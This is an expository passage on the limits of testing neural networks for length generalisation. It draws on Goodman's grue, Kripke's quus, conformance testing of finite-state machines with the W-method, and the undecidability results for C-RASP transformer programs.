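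Goodman argued that we can't reject grue just because its definition mentions a time, since which definitions mention a time depends on the vocabulary. If *bleen* means blue before *t* and green afterwards, someone who grew up with grue and bleen could define green as "grue before *t* and bleen afterwards". In the same way, parity can be described as agreeing with the reversed language *L'* up to length *N* and contradicting it afterwards. Goodman's solution was to prefer terms that have a record of successful predictions. For trained networks, this would mean looking at how similar networks have behaved on longer inputs.

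A different reply comes from formal learning theory. Suppose the only possibilities are that all emeralds are green or that they are grue for some *t*, and compare two methods of guessing. One guesses that all emeralds are green until a blue one turns up, and then guesses the matching grue hypothesis. It ends with the right answer in every case and changes its guess at most once. The other always guesses that the next emerald will be blue, so it never reaches the right answer if all emeralds are green. The Stanford Encyclopedia article emphasises that this comparison doesn't depend on treating grue as less plausible than green or on the vocabulary used.

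That is a good reason for a tester to work with the hypothesis that a network decides parity at every length. It doesn't make the hypothesis probable, and the recommendation can change depending on which possibilities the tester allows. Oliver Schulte and David Chart describe versions of the problem in which guessing grue is the better strategy. For some networks it is even natural to expect a switch, as when a transformer with learned position vectors reaches positions that never occurred in training.

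Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein gives an example closer to computation. In Verheggen's version, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant *quus*, a function that gives the ordinary sum for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All the person's past answers fit both functions, so the sceptic asks what makes 125, rather than 5, the right answer to 68 + 57.

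*Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* notes that Kripke himself compares the argument with Goodman's. Kripke's conclusion is more radical, because Goodman asks which prediction the evidence supports, while Kripke's sceptic denies that there is any fact about which function the person meant. A common reply is that the person was already disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* covers three objections to this reply: a person's dispositions are finite and do not extend to numbers too large to take in, people are also disposed to make systematic mistakes, and what someone would say is different from what they ought to say.

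Other philosophers have appealed to idealised dispositions, or what a person would say with unlimited time and memory. Some have argued instead that meaning something is a basic fact that needs no further explanation. David Lewis replied that addition is a more natural function than quus, and so a better candidate for what people mean. In his own "sceptical solution", Kripke gives up the search for a fact that determines what someone means and looks instead at when a community accepts that someone has grasped addition.

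Kripke argued that we can't answer the sceptic by appealing to how a machine is built, because a physical machine handles only finitely many numbers before it wears out, and it can malfunction. Whether an output is a malfunction depends on which function the designer intended, and we can't determine that from the machine's behaviour. The same problem arises for a network. The same weights may give identical outputs with exact arithmetic and with 16-bit rounding on every short string but different outputs on very long ones, and some inputs are too long for any chip to process.

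For a network, however, people can settle the question by specifying every part of what Cui and colleagues call a fixed system. The system's answer to every input is then a mathematical fact, and so is whether it decides parity at every length. The tests may not reveal that fact, so Goodman's problem of generalizing from tested to untested inputs remains.

### Whether to trust the simplest rule

Many people would prefer parity to parity with an exception at length 51 as an explanation of the test results, because it is simpler. A learner that chooses the simplest language consistent with its data makes this preference precise. It is Gold's learner with the list arranged in order of complexity, and Chen and colleagues call it the Minimum-Complexity Interpolator. Like any learner of this kind, it will eventually be right, but Gold's guarantee gives no length by which this will happen.

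Which rule is simpler also depends on how simplicity is measured. A finite automaton needs two states to compute parity, but many more to switch to a different rule at length 51, because it has to count. In a transformer, the order may be different. Kozachinskiy and Steifer's parity transformer uses positional encodings that grow without limit, while a version that works only up to length 50 can use bounded ones. If simplicity means small numbers inside the network, the restricted version is simpler.

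Even with an agreed measure of simplicity, one needs a reason to expect the network to follow the simplest rule. The philosopher Kevin Kelly compares a fixed preference for simple hypotheses to a stopped watch, which may show the right time but can't be relied on to do so. Learning theorists have proved "Ockham theorems", which show that, under certain conditions, a method that minimises changes of mind may adopt only the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. These theorems justify choosing parity as a working hypothesis, but they don't imply that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true.

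To get a probability, one has to assume that simple programs are more likely from the start. Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to do this in the 1960s, in which each extra bit in a program halves its weight. Let *c* be the number of bits it takes to add an instruction to switch, not counting the length *m* at which the switch happens. Specifying *m* takes roughly $\log_2 m + 2\log_2\log_2 m$ more. After the network has passed every test up to length *N*, the combined weight of all the programs that switch later, relative to plain parity, is approximately

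$$2^{-c}\sum_{m>N} \frac{1}{m(\log_2 m)^2} \approx 2^{-c}\,\frac{0.69}{\log_2 N}$$

If *c* is 10, the odds in favour of parity are about 15,000 to 1 after tests up to length 1,000, and 29,000 to 1 after tests up to length one million. Nearly all the confidence comes from the assumed value of *c*, since making the tests a thousand times longer only about doubles the odds. The calculation also includes just one kind of switch and ignores that round numbers such as $2^{20}$ have much shorter descriptions.

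The value of *c* is appropriate only if training produces switching networks about as rarely as the formula assumes. A transformer with a table of learned position vectors may need no extra instruction to switch, because the switch happens wherever the trained part of the table ends. Estimating how often training produces such networks requires examining other trained networks or studying the training process. Passing more tests up to length *N* with the same network does not provide that evidence.

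## When finitely many tests are enough: machines with bounded memory

If a machine's memory is small enough, a tester can calculate how long the tests must be and does not have to judge which rules are likely. This applies to finite automata, such as the two-state machine for parity.

A finite automaton has a finite set *Q* of states, a start state $q_0$ and a set *F* of accepting states. Its transition function δ gives the next state, so a machine in state *q* that reads the symbol *a* moves to $\delta(q,a)$. The machine outputs yes if it is in an accepting state when the string ends. In the parity machine, "even" is both the start state and the only accepting state.

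Chen and colleagues show that a learner can identify any automaton with at most *c* states from its answers on all strings of up to $2c-2$ symbols. This works because any two such automata that decide different languages give different answers on at least one of those strings.

### Why small automata soon disagree

To prove this, put the states of both automata, at most 2*c* in total, into one list, and imagine starting from any of them. For each number *k*, sort the states into groups so that two states share a group if they lead to the same answer on every string of up to *k* symbols. When *k* is 0, the only string is the empty one, so there are two groups: the accepting states and the rest. (If all the states were of one kind, the two automata would give the same answer to everything.)

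Raising *k* by one can split a group but never merges two. A group splits if, on the same symbol, two of its states move to states in different groups. Each round of splitting depends only on the groups from the previous round, so if nothing splits in one round, nothing splits again. Until then, every round adds at least one group. There are two groups at the start and never more than 2*c*, so the splitting ends after at most $2c-2$ rounds. The automata decide different languages, so by then their start states are in different groups. Therefore the two automata give different answers on some string of at most $2c-2$ symbols.

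One rival to parity, for example, counts 1s only up to two. Its states are "none", "one" and "two or more", and it answers yes in the first and last. Once it reaches "two or more", it stays there.

| Longest strings considered | Groups of states |
|---|---|
| 0 | {even, none, two or more}, {odd, one} |
| 1 | {even, none}, {two or more}, {odd, one} |
| 2 | {even, none}, {two or more}, {odd}, {one} |
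| 3 | all five states separate |

The start states, "even" and "none", separate at length 3, where the parity machine rejects the string 111 and the rival accepts it. The formula with *c* = 3 gives a limit of 4 because it allows for six states, and the two machines have only five in total.

If two automata with *m* and *n* states disagree on any string, they disagree on one of length at most $m+n-2$. The parity machine has two states, so a machine with *m* states that doesn't decide parity must make a mistake on some string of at most *m* bits. Suppose a network gives the right answer on every string of up to 50 bits, and we know that it is equivalent to some finite automaton. Then either it decides parity at every length or the automaton has at least 51 states. This bound can't be raised, because a 51-state machine that counts 1s only up to 50 makes its first mistake on a string of 51 1s.

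### Fault domains and complete test suites

Trying every string up to the limit takes far too many tests unless the machines are tiny. For two automata with 50 states each, the limit is 98 symbols, and there are more than $6 \times 10^{29}$ bit strings that long or shorter. Engineers who test circuits and communication protocols therefore use only selected strings.

They usually work with Mealy machines, which are finite automata that produce an output at every step instead of one answer at the end. A second function, λ, gives the output $\lambda(q,a)$ when a machine in state *q* receives the input *a*. Vaandrager and Melse (2025), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, use a turnstile as an example. It has two states and accepts two inputs, a coin (*c*) and a push on the bar (*p*):

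| State | Coin | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | no response; becomes unlocked | "locked"; stays locked |
| Unlocked | no response; stays unlocked | "free"; becomes locked |

This table is the specification, which describes the machine the tester wants. The tester can give a real turnstile inputs and observe its outputs, but cannot look inside it. Since no finite set of tests exposes every conceivable fault, the tester must first state the set of machines the real one might be, called the fault domain. A test suite is complete for a fault domain if every machine in the domain that passes all the tests behaves like the specification on every input. A complete test suite is Budd and Angluin's adequate test set, applied to machines with states.

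The most common fault domain contains all machines with at most *m* states. *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (2026) counts only states that the machine can reach and that differ in behaviour, since no test could detect any others. It also assumes that the tester can reliably reset the machine before each test.

Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, add the assumption that the machine does not change during the tests. They also make the usual assumption that faults do not add states. The only possible faults are then transitions that produce the wrong output or lead to the wrong state.

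### Testing a turnstile with the W-method

M. P. Vasilevskii (1973) and T. S. Chow (1978) independently showed how to build complete test suites that stay fairly small when the tested machine has few extra states. Vaandrager's *A New Perspective on Conformance Testing Based on Apartness* describes their construction, known as the W-method, in three steps.

The tester first chooses a state cover *A*, a set of input sequences that together reach every state of the specification. For the turnstile, *A* contains the empty sequence, which leaves it locked, and *c*, which unlocks it. The next step is to choose a characterisation set *W*, whose sequences tell the states apart by their outputs. Here *W* needs only *p*, because a push gives "locked" in one state and "free" in the other. Finally, if the real machine may have up to *k* more states than the specification, the test suite is

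$$T = A \cdot I^{\le k+1} \cdot W$$

where $I^{\le k+1}$ contains every sequence of at most $k+1$ inputs, including the empty one. Each test is a sequence from *A*, followed by one from $I^{\le k+1}$ and one from *W*.

With no extra states, the formula gives the tests *p*, *cp*, *pp*, *ccp* and *cpp*. A machine that passes a test also passes every prefix of that test, so the tester only has to run *pp*, *ccp* and *cpp*. Suppose a machine with at most two states passes all three. A push at the start gives "locked" and a push after a coin gives "free", so the start state and the state after a coin must be different, and the machine has no others. The second push in *pp* shows that pushing the locked turnstile leaves it locked. The test *ccp* shows that a second coin leaves it unlocked, and *cpp* shows that going through locks it again. The three tests have checked every transition and every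 output, so a longer input cannot reveal a fault.

Extra states require more tests, because the tester has to find them. The tests in *A* · *W* show that the sequences in *A* lead the real machine to as many different states as the specification has. If no single input after any of these sequences leads to a new state, there are no others. So if there are at most *k* extra states, some sequence from *A* followed by at most *k* inputs reaches each state.

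The tester can follow an input of any length one symbol at a time, starting with the empty sequence. Suppose that some sequence σ, a member of *A* followed by at most *k* inputs, leads both the specification and the real machine to the same states as the input so far. The suite has checked the output for the next symbol *a*. The sequence σ*a* may be one input too long to continue with, but the real machine can reach its new state by another sequence τ that is short enough. The real machine therefore gives the same responses to *W* after σ*a* and τ, and the tests have shown that these match the specification's responses. Because *W* tells all the specification's states apart, the specification must also be in the same state after both sequences. The tester can then replace σ*a* by τ and continue with the next symbol, so the suite has already checked every step, however long the input.

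For a larger specification, the saving is enormous. According to Lee and Yannakakis, a machine with *n* states, no two of them equivalent, has a characterisation set of at most $n-1$ sequences, each with at most $n-1$ inputs. With 50 states, two possible inputs and no extra states, the W-method needs at most

$$50 \times 3 \times 49 = 7{,}350$$

tests of no more than 99 inputs each. There are about $6 \times 10^{29}$ sequences of 99 inputs.

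*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to automata with several possible next states and to automata that assign an integer to each string. The tester must still choose a fault domain.

The size of a suite depends much more on *k* than on the size of the specification. For the turnstile, the number of tests left after removing those that begin a longer one is

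$$3 \times 2^k$$

which gives 6 tests for one extra state, 3,072 for ten and more than three billion for thirty. The suite includes every sequence of $k+1$ inputs, so each extra state multiplies its size by about the number of possible inputs.

### Moore's combination lock

Choosing the tests more cleverly does not avoid this growth. Edward Moore, whose 1956 paper introduced the basic framework for testing finite-state machines, gave the example of a combination lock.

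Suppose the specification always outputs "no", which takes one state. The real machine also outputs "no", except that it outputs "yes" at the fifth input if the first five form a secret combination. It needs five states to count the correct inputs so far, from zero to four, and a sixth in which it has jammed and always outputs "no". A tester who gets the first four inputs right and the fifth wrong sees the same outputs as one who gets all five wrong.

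If the inputs are tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible combinations is

$$50{,}000^5 \approx 3 \times 10^{23}$$

Each test tries only one combination. If a test suite leaves out any combination, the lock with that combination passes every test. A complete suite for machines with up to six states must therefore try all $3 \times 10^{23}$ combinations, which would take about ten billion years at a million tests a second. If the lock started again after a wrong input instead of jamming, one long test could try many combinations, but the total number of tokens would still be about $3 \times 10^{23}$, because each new token completes only one sequence of five.

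The fault is hard to find because there are so many combinations to try, even though each is only five tokens long and the lock has only five more states than the specification. A limit on memory guarantees that some short test exposes the fault, but the tester may have no way to find that test except by trying nearly all the short tests.

### Limiting where the extra states are

Vaandrager and Melse doubt that testers can justify a small limit on the number of states. Each additional yes-or-no variable in a program may double the number of states, so even a minor programming mistake can add many. F. C. Hennie had already asked in 1964 for practical tests that would allow the number of states to increase appreciably.

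Vaandrager and Melse's solution is to limit how far the extra states are from familiar ones. They assume that some sequence from *A*, followed by at most *k* further inputs, reaches every state of the real machine. With *n* sequences in *A* and *l* possible inputs, such a machine can have up to

$$n + (1 + l + \dots + l^{k-1})(nl - n + 1)$$

states, provided that *A* also contains the beginnings of all its sequences. For the turnstile with *k* = 1, this is five, whereas the older theory allows only three. The difference is much larger in their example of a FreeBSD server's implementation of TCP, the protocol that manages most internet connections. Its model has 55 states and 13 inputs. With *k* = 2, the older limit is 57 states and the new one is 9,309.

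The tester needs no extra tests to gain this. Vaandrager and Melse prove that suites from the W-method, and from several of its refinements, are already complete for the larger fault domain. This holds for the W-method because its argument uses the limit on the number of states only to establish that every state can be reached by a sequence from *A* followed by at most *k* further inputs, which Vaandrager and Melse assume directly. They also include machines in which two sequences from *A* lead to equivalent states, since those machines fail the tests anyway. With that addition, their fault domain contains every machine in the older one.

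Some other methods give suites that are complete only for the older domain. For the turnstile with one extra state, the SPYH method produces five tests: *cccp*, *ccpp*, *cppp*, *pcpcp* and *ppp*. The W-method produces six, with *pcp* and *cpcp* in place of *pcpcp*. Vaandrager and Melse describe a faulty five-state turnstile that gives a wrong output on *cpcp* but passes all five SPYH tests. In *pcpcp*, the first push moves the faulty turnstile to another state, from which *cpcp* gives the correct outputs. The W-method detects the fault because it runs *cpcp* from the initial state.

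The new assumption helps when a mistake creates many states, all within a few steps of familiar ones. It does not help with the combination lock, which has few states but includes one that can be reached only by entering four correct tokens. The lock requires *k* = 4, so the suite again includes every sequence of five tokens.

Vaandrager and Melse leave open the empirical question of whether real faults are usually close to familiar states. They cite an experiment in which Hübner, Huang and Peleska introduced bugs into software for a train speed monitor and an airbag controller. Test suites from the W-method and one of its refinements were significantly better at finding bugs than random tests, even when the bugs were outside the fault domain. This is encouraging for handwritten control software, but it is weak evidence about a neural network, whose mistakes come from training and may depend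 on quite different combinations of inputs.

### How many states a deployed model might have

The theory applies in principle to a language model that replaces old text with a summary and always chooses the most probable token, because such a system is a finite automaton. Starting a new conversation works as a reset if the system keeps nothing from earlier conversations. The developer must also not update the model during the tests.

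As before, a window of a million tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 has about $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ possible contents. If each of these is a separate state, and an automaton with no more states can give the right answers, then running every test of up to about $2 \times 10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ tokens would determine the model's behaviour at every length, but nobody could run even one test that long.

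This is a rough calculation, not a published result. It treats the text in the window as the system's whole memory, so it leaves out anything else the context manager stores. It also counts only full windows, which makes little difference. Its most serious simplification is treating every possible text as reachable and different in its effects. For parity, the texts "an odd number of 1s so far" and "the count is odd" might lead to the same answers from then on, in which case they would count as one state. The number of states that matter could be far smaller, perhaps only two. But a tester trying to prove that the model decides parity cannot assume there are only two, because whether the model works that way is what the tests are meant to establish.

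Any conclusion from testing would depend almost entirely on Vaandrager and Melse's assumption here. For a specification with two states and *k* = 2, their formula allows about 20 billion states, and the W-method needs about $2 \times 10^{15}$ tests even if *W* contains a single sequence. Using that suite would mean assuming that almost all of the $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ possible texts are equivalent to one another. To allow a separate state for every text, *k* would have to be about a million.

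Reading the summaries would help a little. Lee and Yannakakis discuss machines that report their current state on request. If the report is reliable, the tester doesn't need *W* and can follow a path through every transition of the specification, checking the reported state each time. A summary that replaces all the earlier text comes close to such a report, because it is then all the system has in memory. But if summaries have 1,000 tokens, there are up to $10^{5{,}000}$ of them, and the tester would have to try every possible continuation after each one. To reduce that number, the tester would have to establish that summaries with the same meaning always have the same effect on the model, which can't be done from their wording alone.

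## How long must the tests be? Computable and uncomputable bounds

A test length based on the number of states is impossibly long for a language model, because almost every text in its window might be a separate state. But describing how a network computes its answers can take much less space than listing its states. No finite automaton can decide majority, for example, because it would have to remember an unlimited count, but a one-line program can. A tester might therefore limit the size of the program instead of the number of states, and ask how long the tests must be under that limit.

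Chen and colleagues answer with a quantity called length complexity. It applies to any way of describing languages, such as automata, grammars or programs, that has only finitely many descriptions of each size and comes with an algorithm for working out whether a string is in the language described. The length complexity $N(c)$ is the shortest length such that any two different languages with descriptions of size at most *c* already differ on some string no longer than it:

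$$N(c) = \max_{L \neq L'} \; \min\{|x| : x \text{ is in exactly one of } L \text{ and } L'\}$$

Here *L* and *L'* range over the languages with descriptions of size at most *c*. There are finitely many such pairs, so $N(c)$ is always finite. For automata, with size measured in states, $N(c)$ is at most $2c-2$. Two-state machines reach this limit, since the parity machine and a machine that accepts only strings without 1s agree on every string of at most one bit but disagree on 11.

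No learner can guarantee success if the tests stop short of length $N(c)$, because two different languages of size at most *c* may both fit the results, and a learner that picks one is wrong if the other is correct. Tests up to length $N(c)$ leave only one language of size at most *c*, so a tester who knows *c* and can calculate $N(c)$, or any larger number, can tell when to stop, which Gold's learner cannot.

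For a neural network, *c* is easy to find. The weights and the architecture describe the network completely, so the number of weights and their precision give the size of the description. Calculating $N(c)$ is the difficult part.

### Test lengths and the equivalence problem

The equivalence problem is to decide, from two descriptions, whether they give the same output on every string. Chen and colleagues prove that some program can calculate an upper bound on $N(c)$ for every $c$ if and only if some program solves the equivalence problem.

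The first half of the proof works like Budd and colleagues' argument about adequate test sets. Suppose a program computes a bound $F(c)$ that is never smaller than $N(c)$. We can then compare two descriptions by running both on every string of length up to $F(c)$, where $c$ is the size of the larger one. If they agree on all of these strings, they describe the same language, because descriptions of different languages, each of size at most $c$, disagree on some string of length at most $N(c)$.

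Now suppose that a program solves the equivalence problem. We can then compute $N(c)$ by listing all pairs of descriptions of size at most $c$ and using the program to discard the equivalent pairs. For each remaining pair, we try strings in order of length until the two answers differ, and note the length. Each search must end because the two languages are different. $N(c)$ is the greatest length noted. If we didn't discard the equivalent pairs, the search would run forever on the first one.

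A context-free grammar is a set of rules for replacing symbols. For example, the rules "replace S by aSb" and "replace S by ab" generate ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. A standard algorithm can check whether a grammar generates a particular string, in time proportional to the cube of the string's length. But equivalence is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can decide whether two grammars generate the same strings, even if each rule introduces at most one replaceable symbol. Therefore, no program can calculate a sufficient test length from a grammar's size.

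It follows that for every function *F* a program can calculate, such as a tower of *c* exponents, $N(c)$ for grammars is greater than $F(c)$ at infinitely many sizes *c*. If there were only finitely many such sizes, a program could store a larger value for each of them and would then have a valid bound for every size. Gold's theorem still applies, so a learner that sees longer and longer strings will eventually find the right grammar.

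### C-RASP, a language for counting

Whether transformers resemble automata or grammars in this respect depends on the kind of transformer. Much of the research uses C-RASP, a small programming language that Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024. At each position in the string, a C-RASP program counts how many positions so far meet some condition. It can add and subtract counts, compare them with each other or with constants, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". Its answer is the result at the last position.

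The following program, from *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026), recognises strings of correctly matched brackets with at most four levels of nesting.

| Line | Condition at the current position |
|---|---|
| 1 | opening brackets so far minus closing brackets so far is at least 0 |
| 2 | the same difference is at most 4 |
| 3 | lines 1 and 2 have held at every position so far |
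| 4 | the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far are equal |
| 5 (the answer) | lines 3 and 4 both hold |

On the string (()))( the difference takes the values 1, 2, 1, 0, −1 and 0. Line 4 holds at the end, but line 1 fails at the fifth position, so the program answers no. The program has depth 2 because line 3 counts the positions where line 1 or line 2 fails, a count that must be zero, and lines 1 and 2 already contain counts.

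Constants make even such simple programs hard to tell apart. A limit of a million levels instead of four takes only 20 bits to write down, but the shortest string that distinguishes this program from one with a limit of 1,000,001 has 2,000,002 brackets.

C-RASP programs recognise exactly the same languages as transformers that have no positional encodings and in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Every number outside attention has a fixed number of bits, but inside attention the network adds up the contributions from all positions without rounding the total. The number of layers matches the depth of the program.

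The network can count exactly because the total is not rounded. To check line 1, a layer can give each opening bracket the value +1 and each closing bracket −1, and attend equally to all positions. The result is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets, divided by the number of positions. If a string of about a million symbols has one closing bracket too many, this average is roughly −0.000001. The network rounds it down to the next number it can represent, which is also negative, so the sign is correct however long the string is.

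### A guarantee that gives no length

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that an idealised learner eventually succeeds on every language that has a C-RASP program. For each *n*, the learner considers transformers with a context window of *n* tokens that give the right output on all inputs up to length $n/2$. It chooses one whose penalty is within $1/n$ of the lowest possible. The penalty rises with the number of layers and attention heads, the precision and the size of the weights. It also includes a term that discourages the network from linking distant tokens based only on their positions. For each such language, there is a length $N_0$ such that, whenever *n* is greater than $N_0$, the chosen transformer is right on all inputs up to length *n*.

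These transformers are a scaling family, and without the penalty, a new one could have nothing in common with the last. When the language has a C-RASP program, the penalty stays below a fixed limit, and Huang and colleagues show that the infinite series then uses only finitely many algorithms. They describe each algorithm by a "limit transformer", a single network with an unlimited window. Every wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, and the learner drops it once $n/2$ reaches that length. This is Gold's argument applied to transformers, and like the original, it doesn't show when the learner has dropped the last wrong algorithm. Huang and colleagues leave a practical bound on $N_0$ as an open problem.

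The guarantee also covers an extended version of C-RASP whose programs can use some information about position, such as whether a position's number is even or which symbol came just before. Huang and colleagues prove that no program in this extended version decides parity. A tester who knows that a network is equivalent to such a program therefore knows, without running any tests, that the network fails at parity on some input.

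The guarantee also doesn't cover copying arbitrary strings. In a limit transformer that uses position only in these ways, the calculations on the second *N* symbols can use only an amount of information proportional to $\log N$ from the first *N*, but copying *N* arbitrary bits requires *N* bits of information. The constant of proportionality depends on the network, so a large network may copy quite long strings, but every such network fails on long enough ones.

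Unlike this learner, real training uses only a sample of the inputs and may not find the network with the lowest penalty. Ordinary training also omits the term for distant positions, although Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random starting weights tend to keep that term small in wide networks.

### Bounds for one and two layers

For some shallow programs, there are explicit lengths. Chen and colleagues consider one-layer programs that answer yes to a string of *n* bits when

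$$a \cdot (\text{number of 1s}) - b \cdot n - d > 0$$

where *a*, *b* and *d* are whole numbers between −*T* and *T*, and *a* is positive. They prove that tests up to a length proportional to $T^2$ are enough. Roughly speaking, such a program compares the share of 1s with the fraction $b/a$. Two different fractions with denominators up to *T* are at least $1/T^2$ apart. On strings a few times longer than $T^2$, some share of 1s therefore falls between them, with enough room on either side to outweigh the constant *d*.

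If *T* is 1,000, the tests must reach a length of some multiple of a million bits. Since *T* takes only about ten bits to write down, the bound is already exponential in the written length of the program.

Their two-layer programs have *K* heads in the first layer. At every position, each head checks whether the share of 1s so far exceeds some fraction. The second layer counts the positions where each head's check succeeds, multiplies these counts by whole-number weights, and compares the total with a multiple of *n*. If all the numbers are at most *T*, tests up to length $T^{O(K)}$ are enough, so doubling the number of heads may square the length required.

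The proof represents each string as a path that moves one step right for each symbol and also one step up for each 1. Each head corresponds to a straight line through the starting point, and the program's answer depends only on how much of the path lies above each line. Chen and colleagues show that a limited number of basic shapes can produce every combination of these amounts. If two programs disagree on any path, they disagree on a whole region of paths with one of these shapes. The coefficients that define the region are small whole numbers, so it cannot be extremely thin, and a string of moderate length fits inside it.

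Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, work directly with limit transformers. For two one-layer networks, they find a length *N* such that if the outputs are within ε of each other on all strings up to *N*, they are within a constant times ε on all strings. It is at most proportional to the larger of two terms:

$$2^{p/\gamma} \qquad \text{and} \qquad |\Sigma|^6 \, \Delta^7 \left(\frac{\tau L}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

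Here *p* is the number of bits of precision, γ is the smallest gap between two different attention scores, and *L* measures the size of the weights. The positional encodings repeat every Δ positions, τ is the distance over which attention can depend directly on relative position, and |Σ| is the number of different tokens.

On inputs longer than $2^{p/\gamma}$, rounding leaves attention only on the tokens with the highest score, and the network attends to them equally. The output then depends mainly on the proportions of different tokens in this group. A shorter string with nearly the same proportions gives nearly the same output, so tests on shorter strings in effect cover the long string too.

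With 16 bits of precision and a gap of 1, the first term is 65,536. If the gap is one half, it is more than four billion. The second term is even larger for language models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $|\Sigma|^6$ alone is $10^{30}$. Izzo and colleagues do not know whether the dependence on the gap is real or an artefact of the proof. They trained one-layer transformers to average every *p*-th token (here *p* is the spacing, not the precision), and found that the error levelled off as the test strings got longer. It levelled off at a lower value when the training strings were longer, and at a higher value when *p* was larger. These results agree with the theorem qualitatively but not quantitatively.

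They also prove a bound for certain two-layer networks with unlimited precision. This bound grows exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights. All these results concern approximate outputs. If a network answers yes when its output is positive, two networks whose outputs are always within ε of each other can still give opposite answers on inputs where those outputs are close to zero.

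### From Hilbert's tenth problem to two layers

Chen and colleagues left open whether their method would work for programs with three layers or with added constants, such as the 4 in the bracket example. Yang and colleagues proved that there is no computable bound on test length for C-RASP in general, even at depth 2, so there is none for the matching two-layer transformers either.

Yang and colleagues start their proof from the tenth problem on David Hilbert's 1900 list, which asks for a procedure that decides whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such procedure exists. Yang and colleagues turn each equation into a C-RASP program that accepts at least one string exactly when the equation has a solution.

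Any such equation splits into small ones of the forms $x = c$, $x + y = z$ and $x \cdot y = z$, whose unknowns are non-negative integers. The value of each unknown is the number of times its letter occurs in the string. Constants and addition are then easy to check. For $x = 5$, the program checks that there are five *x*'s, and for $x + y = z$ it checks that there are as many *z*'s as *x*'s and *y*'s together.

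C-RASP cannot multiply two counts, so multiplication requires strings with a special pattern. With *Y* and *Z* as extra letters that serve only as markers, the string for 2 × 3 = 6 is

$$xx\;\; zzyZZY\;\; zzyZZY\;\; zzyZZY$$

There are two *x*'s, three *y*'s and six *z*'s. The program enforces the pattern by comparing counts, where #*y* means the number of *y*'s so far:

| Where | Condition | Effect |
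|---|---|---|
| every position | #*y* equals #*Y* or #*Y* + 1 | *y* and *Y* take turns, starting with *y* |
| each *x* | #*y* = 0 and #*z* = 0 | the *x*'s come first |
| each *z* | #*y* = #*Y* | *z*'s stand only before a *y* |
| each *Z* | #*y* = #*Y* + 1 | *Z*'s stand only between a *y* and the next *Y* |
| each *y* | #*z* − #*Z* = #*x* | each block of *z*'s is as long as the block of *x*'s |
| each *Y* | #*z* = #*Z* | each block of *Z*'s matches the *z*'s before it |
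| the end | #*y* = #*Y* and #*z* = #*Z* | no block is left unfinished |

Each *y* thus comes with as many *z*'s as there are *x*'s, so the total number of *z*'s is the number of *x*'s times the number of *y*'s. The *Z*'s reset the difference to zero after each block so that the program can measure the next one.

To combine the small equations, the program requires the string to have one section per equation, with a separator between sections. It identifies which section a letter is in by counting the separators before it. Finally, it checks that each unknown has the same count in every section whose equation contains it.

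The program that checks whether two numbers have the product 6 and the sum 5 accepts a string of 44 symbols, which contains the pattern above and shorter sections for the sum and the two constants. If we change the sum to 4, there is no solution, so the new program accepts nothing. No procedure can always tell whether a C-RASP program accepts at least one string, because such a procedure would solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which is undecidable. The equivalence problem is therefore undecidable too, since a program accepts nothing exactly when it is equivalent to one that always answers no. By Chen and colleagues' theorem, it follows that there is no computable bound on the length complexity.

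Looking inside separate sections adds a level of counting, so the combined program may have more than two layers. Yang and colleagues reduce the depth by marking the letters with the result of each inner condition. The program then only has to check that the marks are correct. The new program accepts different strings, but it accepts at least one string exactly when the original program does.

Even equations with known solutions can require very long strings. In $x^2 = 61y^2 + 1$, the smallest solution with *y* above zero is *x* = 1,766,319,049 and *y* = 226,153,980. The section that multiplies *x* by itself contains $x^2$ copies each of one letter and its marker, so the shortest accepted string has more than $6 \times 10^{18}$ symbols. Reading it at a billion symbols a second would take about 200 years. On every shorter string, a network that implemented this small program would give the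 same answer as one that always answers no.

The theorem doesn't contradict the earlier bounds. Chen and colleagues' two-layer programs compare only shares of symbols with fixed fractions, and Yang and colleagues prove that such programs cannot recognise brackets nested to a limited depth. In a long string of these brackets, the share of opening brackets is always close to one half. The programs can check whether opening brackets outnumber closing ones, but not whether the difference is four or five. Izzo and colleagues assume that a small change in a layer's input makes only a proportionally small change in its output. An exact test of whether two counts are equal seems to need a large change in output from a small change in input, since one extra letter hardly changes the average in a long string. Yang and colleagues know of three translations from C-RASP to transformers, and all three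 contain a step that can magnify tiny differences without limit, such as rounding or layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size.

### A finite length that no procedure returns

For every size *c*, there is still a finite length $N(c)$ at which testing could stop. By the theorem, no single procedure returns a sufficient length for every *c*, but someone could still prove a bound for one particular size, or for a useful class of programs, as Chen and colleagues did.

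This is similar to the case of the undecidable language *H*, which has a correct two-gate circuit at every length, although no program can compute which circuit it is. The numbers $N(1), N(2), N(3), \dots$ could serve as an advice string, because a machine given $N(c)$ could decide whether any two C-RASP programs of size *c* were equivalent. A program can also approach $N(c)$ from below by looking for disagreements between more pairs on longer strings, and it will eventually reach the right number, but it can never confirm that it has.

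A tester usually knows the right language and only needs to rule out the wrong ones, but in general this is no easier than telling every pair of languages apart. Suppose the network should answer no to every string, which is about the simplest specification possible. With a computable test length for this specification, we could decide whether any given C-RASP program accepts any string at all, and the reduction shows that no procedure can decide this.

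Having the network's weights does not help in general either, because the equivalence problem is undecidable even when both descriptions are given in full. Someone may find a proof that a particular network is right at every length, but no algorithm can settle the question for all networks of this kind.

### Are trained networks like the worst case?

One objection is that nobody trains a transformer to encode a polynomial equation. The theorem depends on programs that keep several exact counts synchronized over extremely long strings, and gradient descent may almost never produce such a program.

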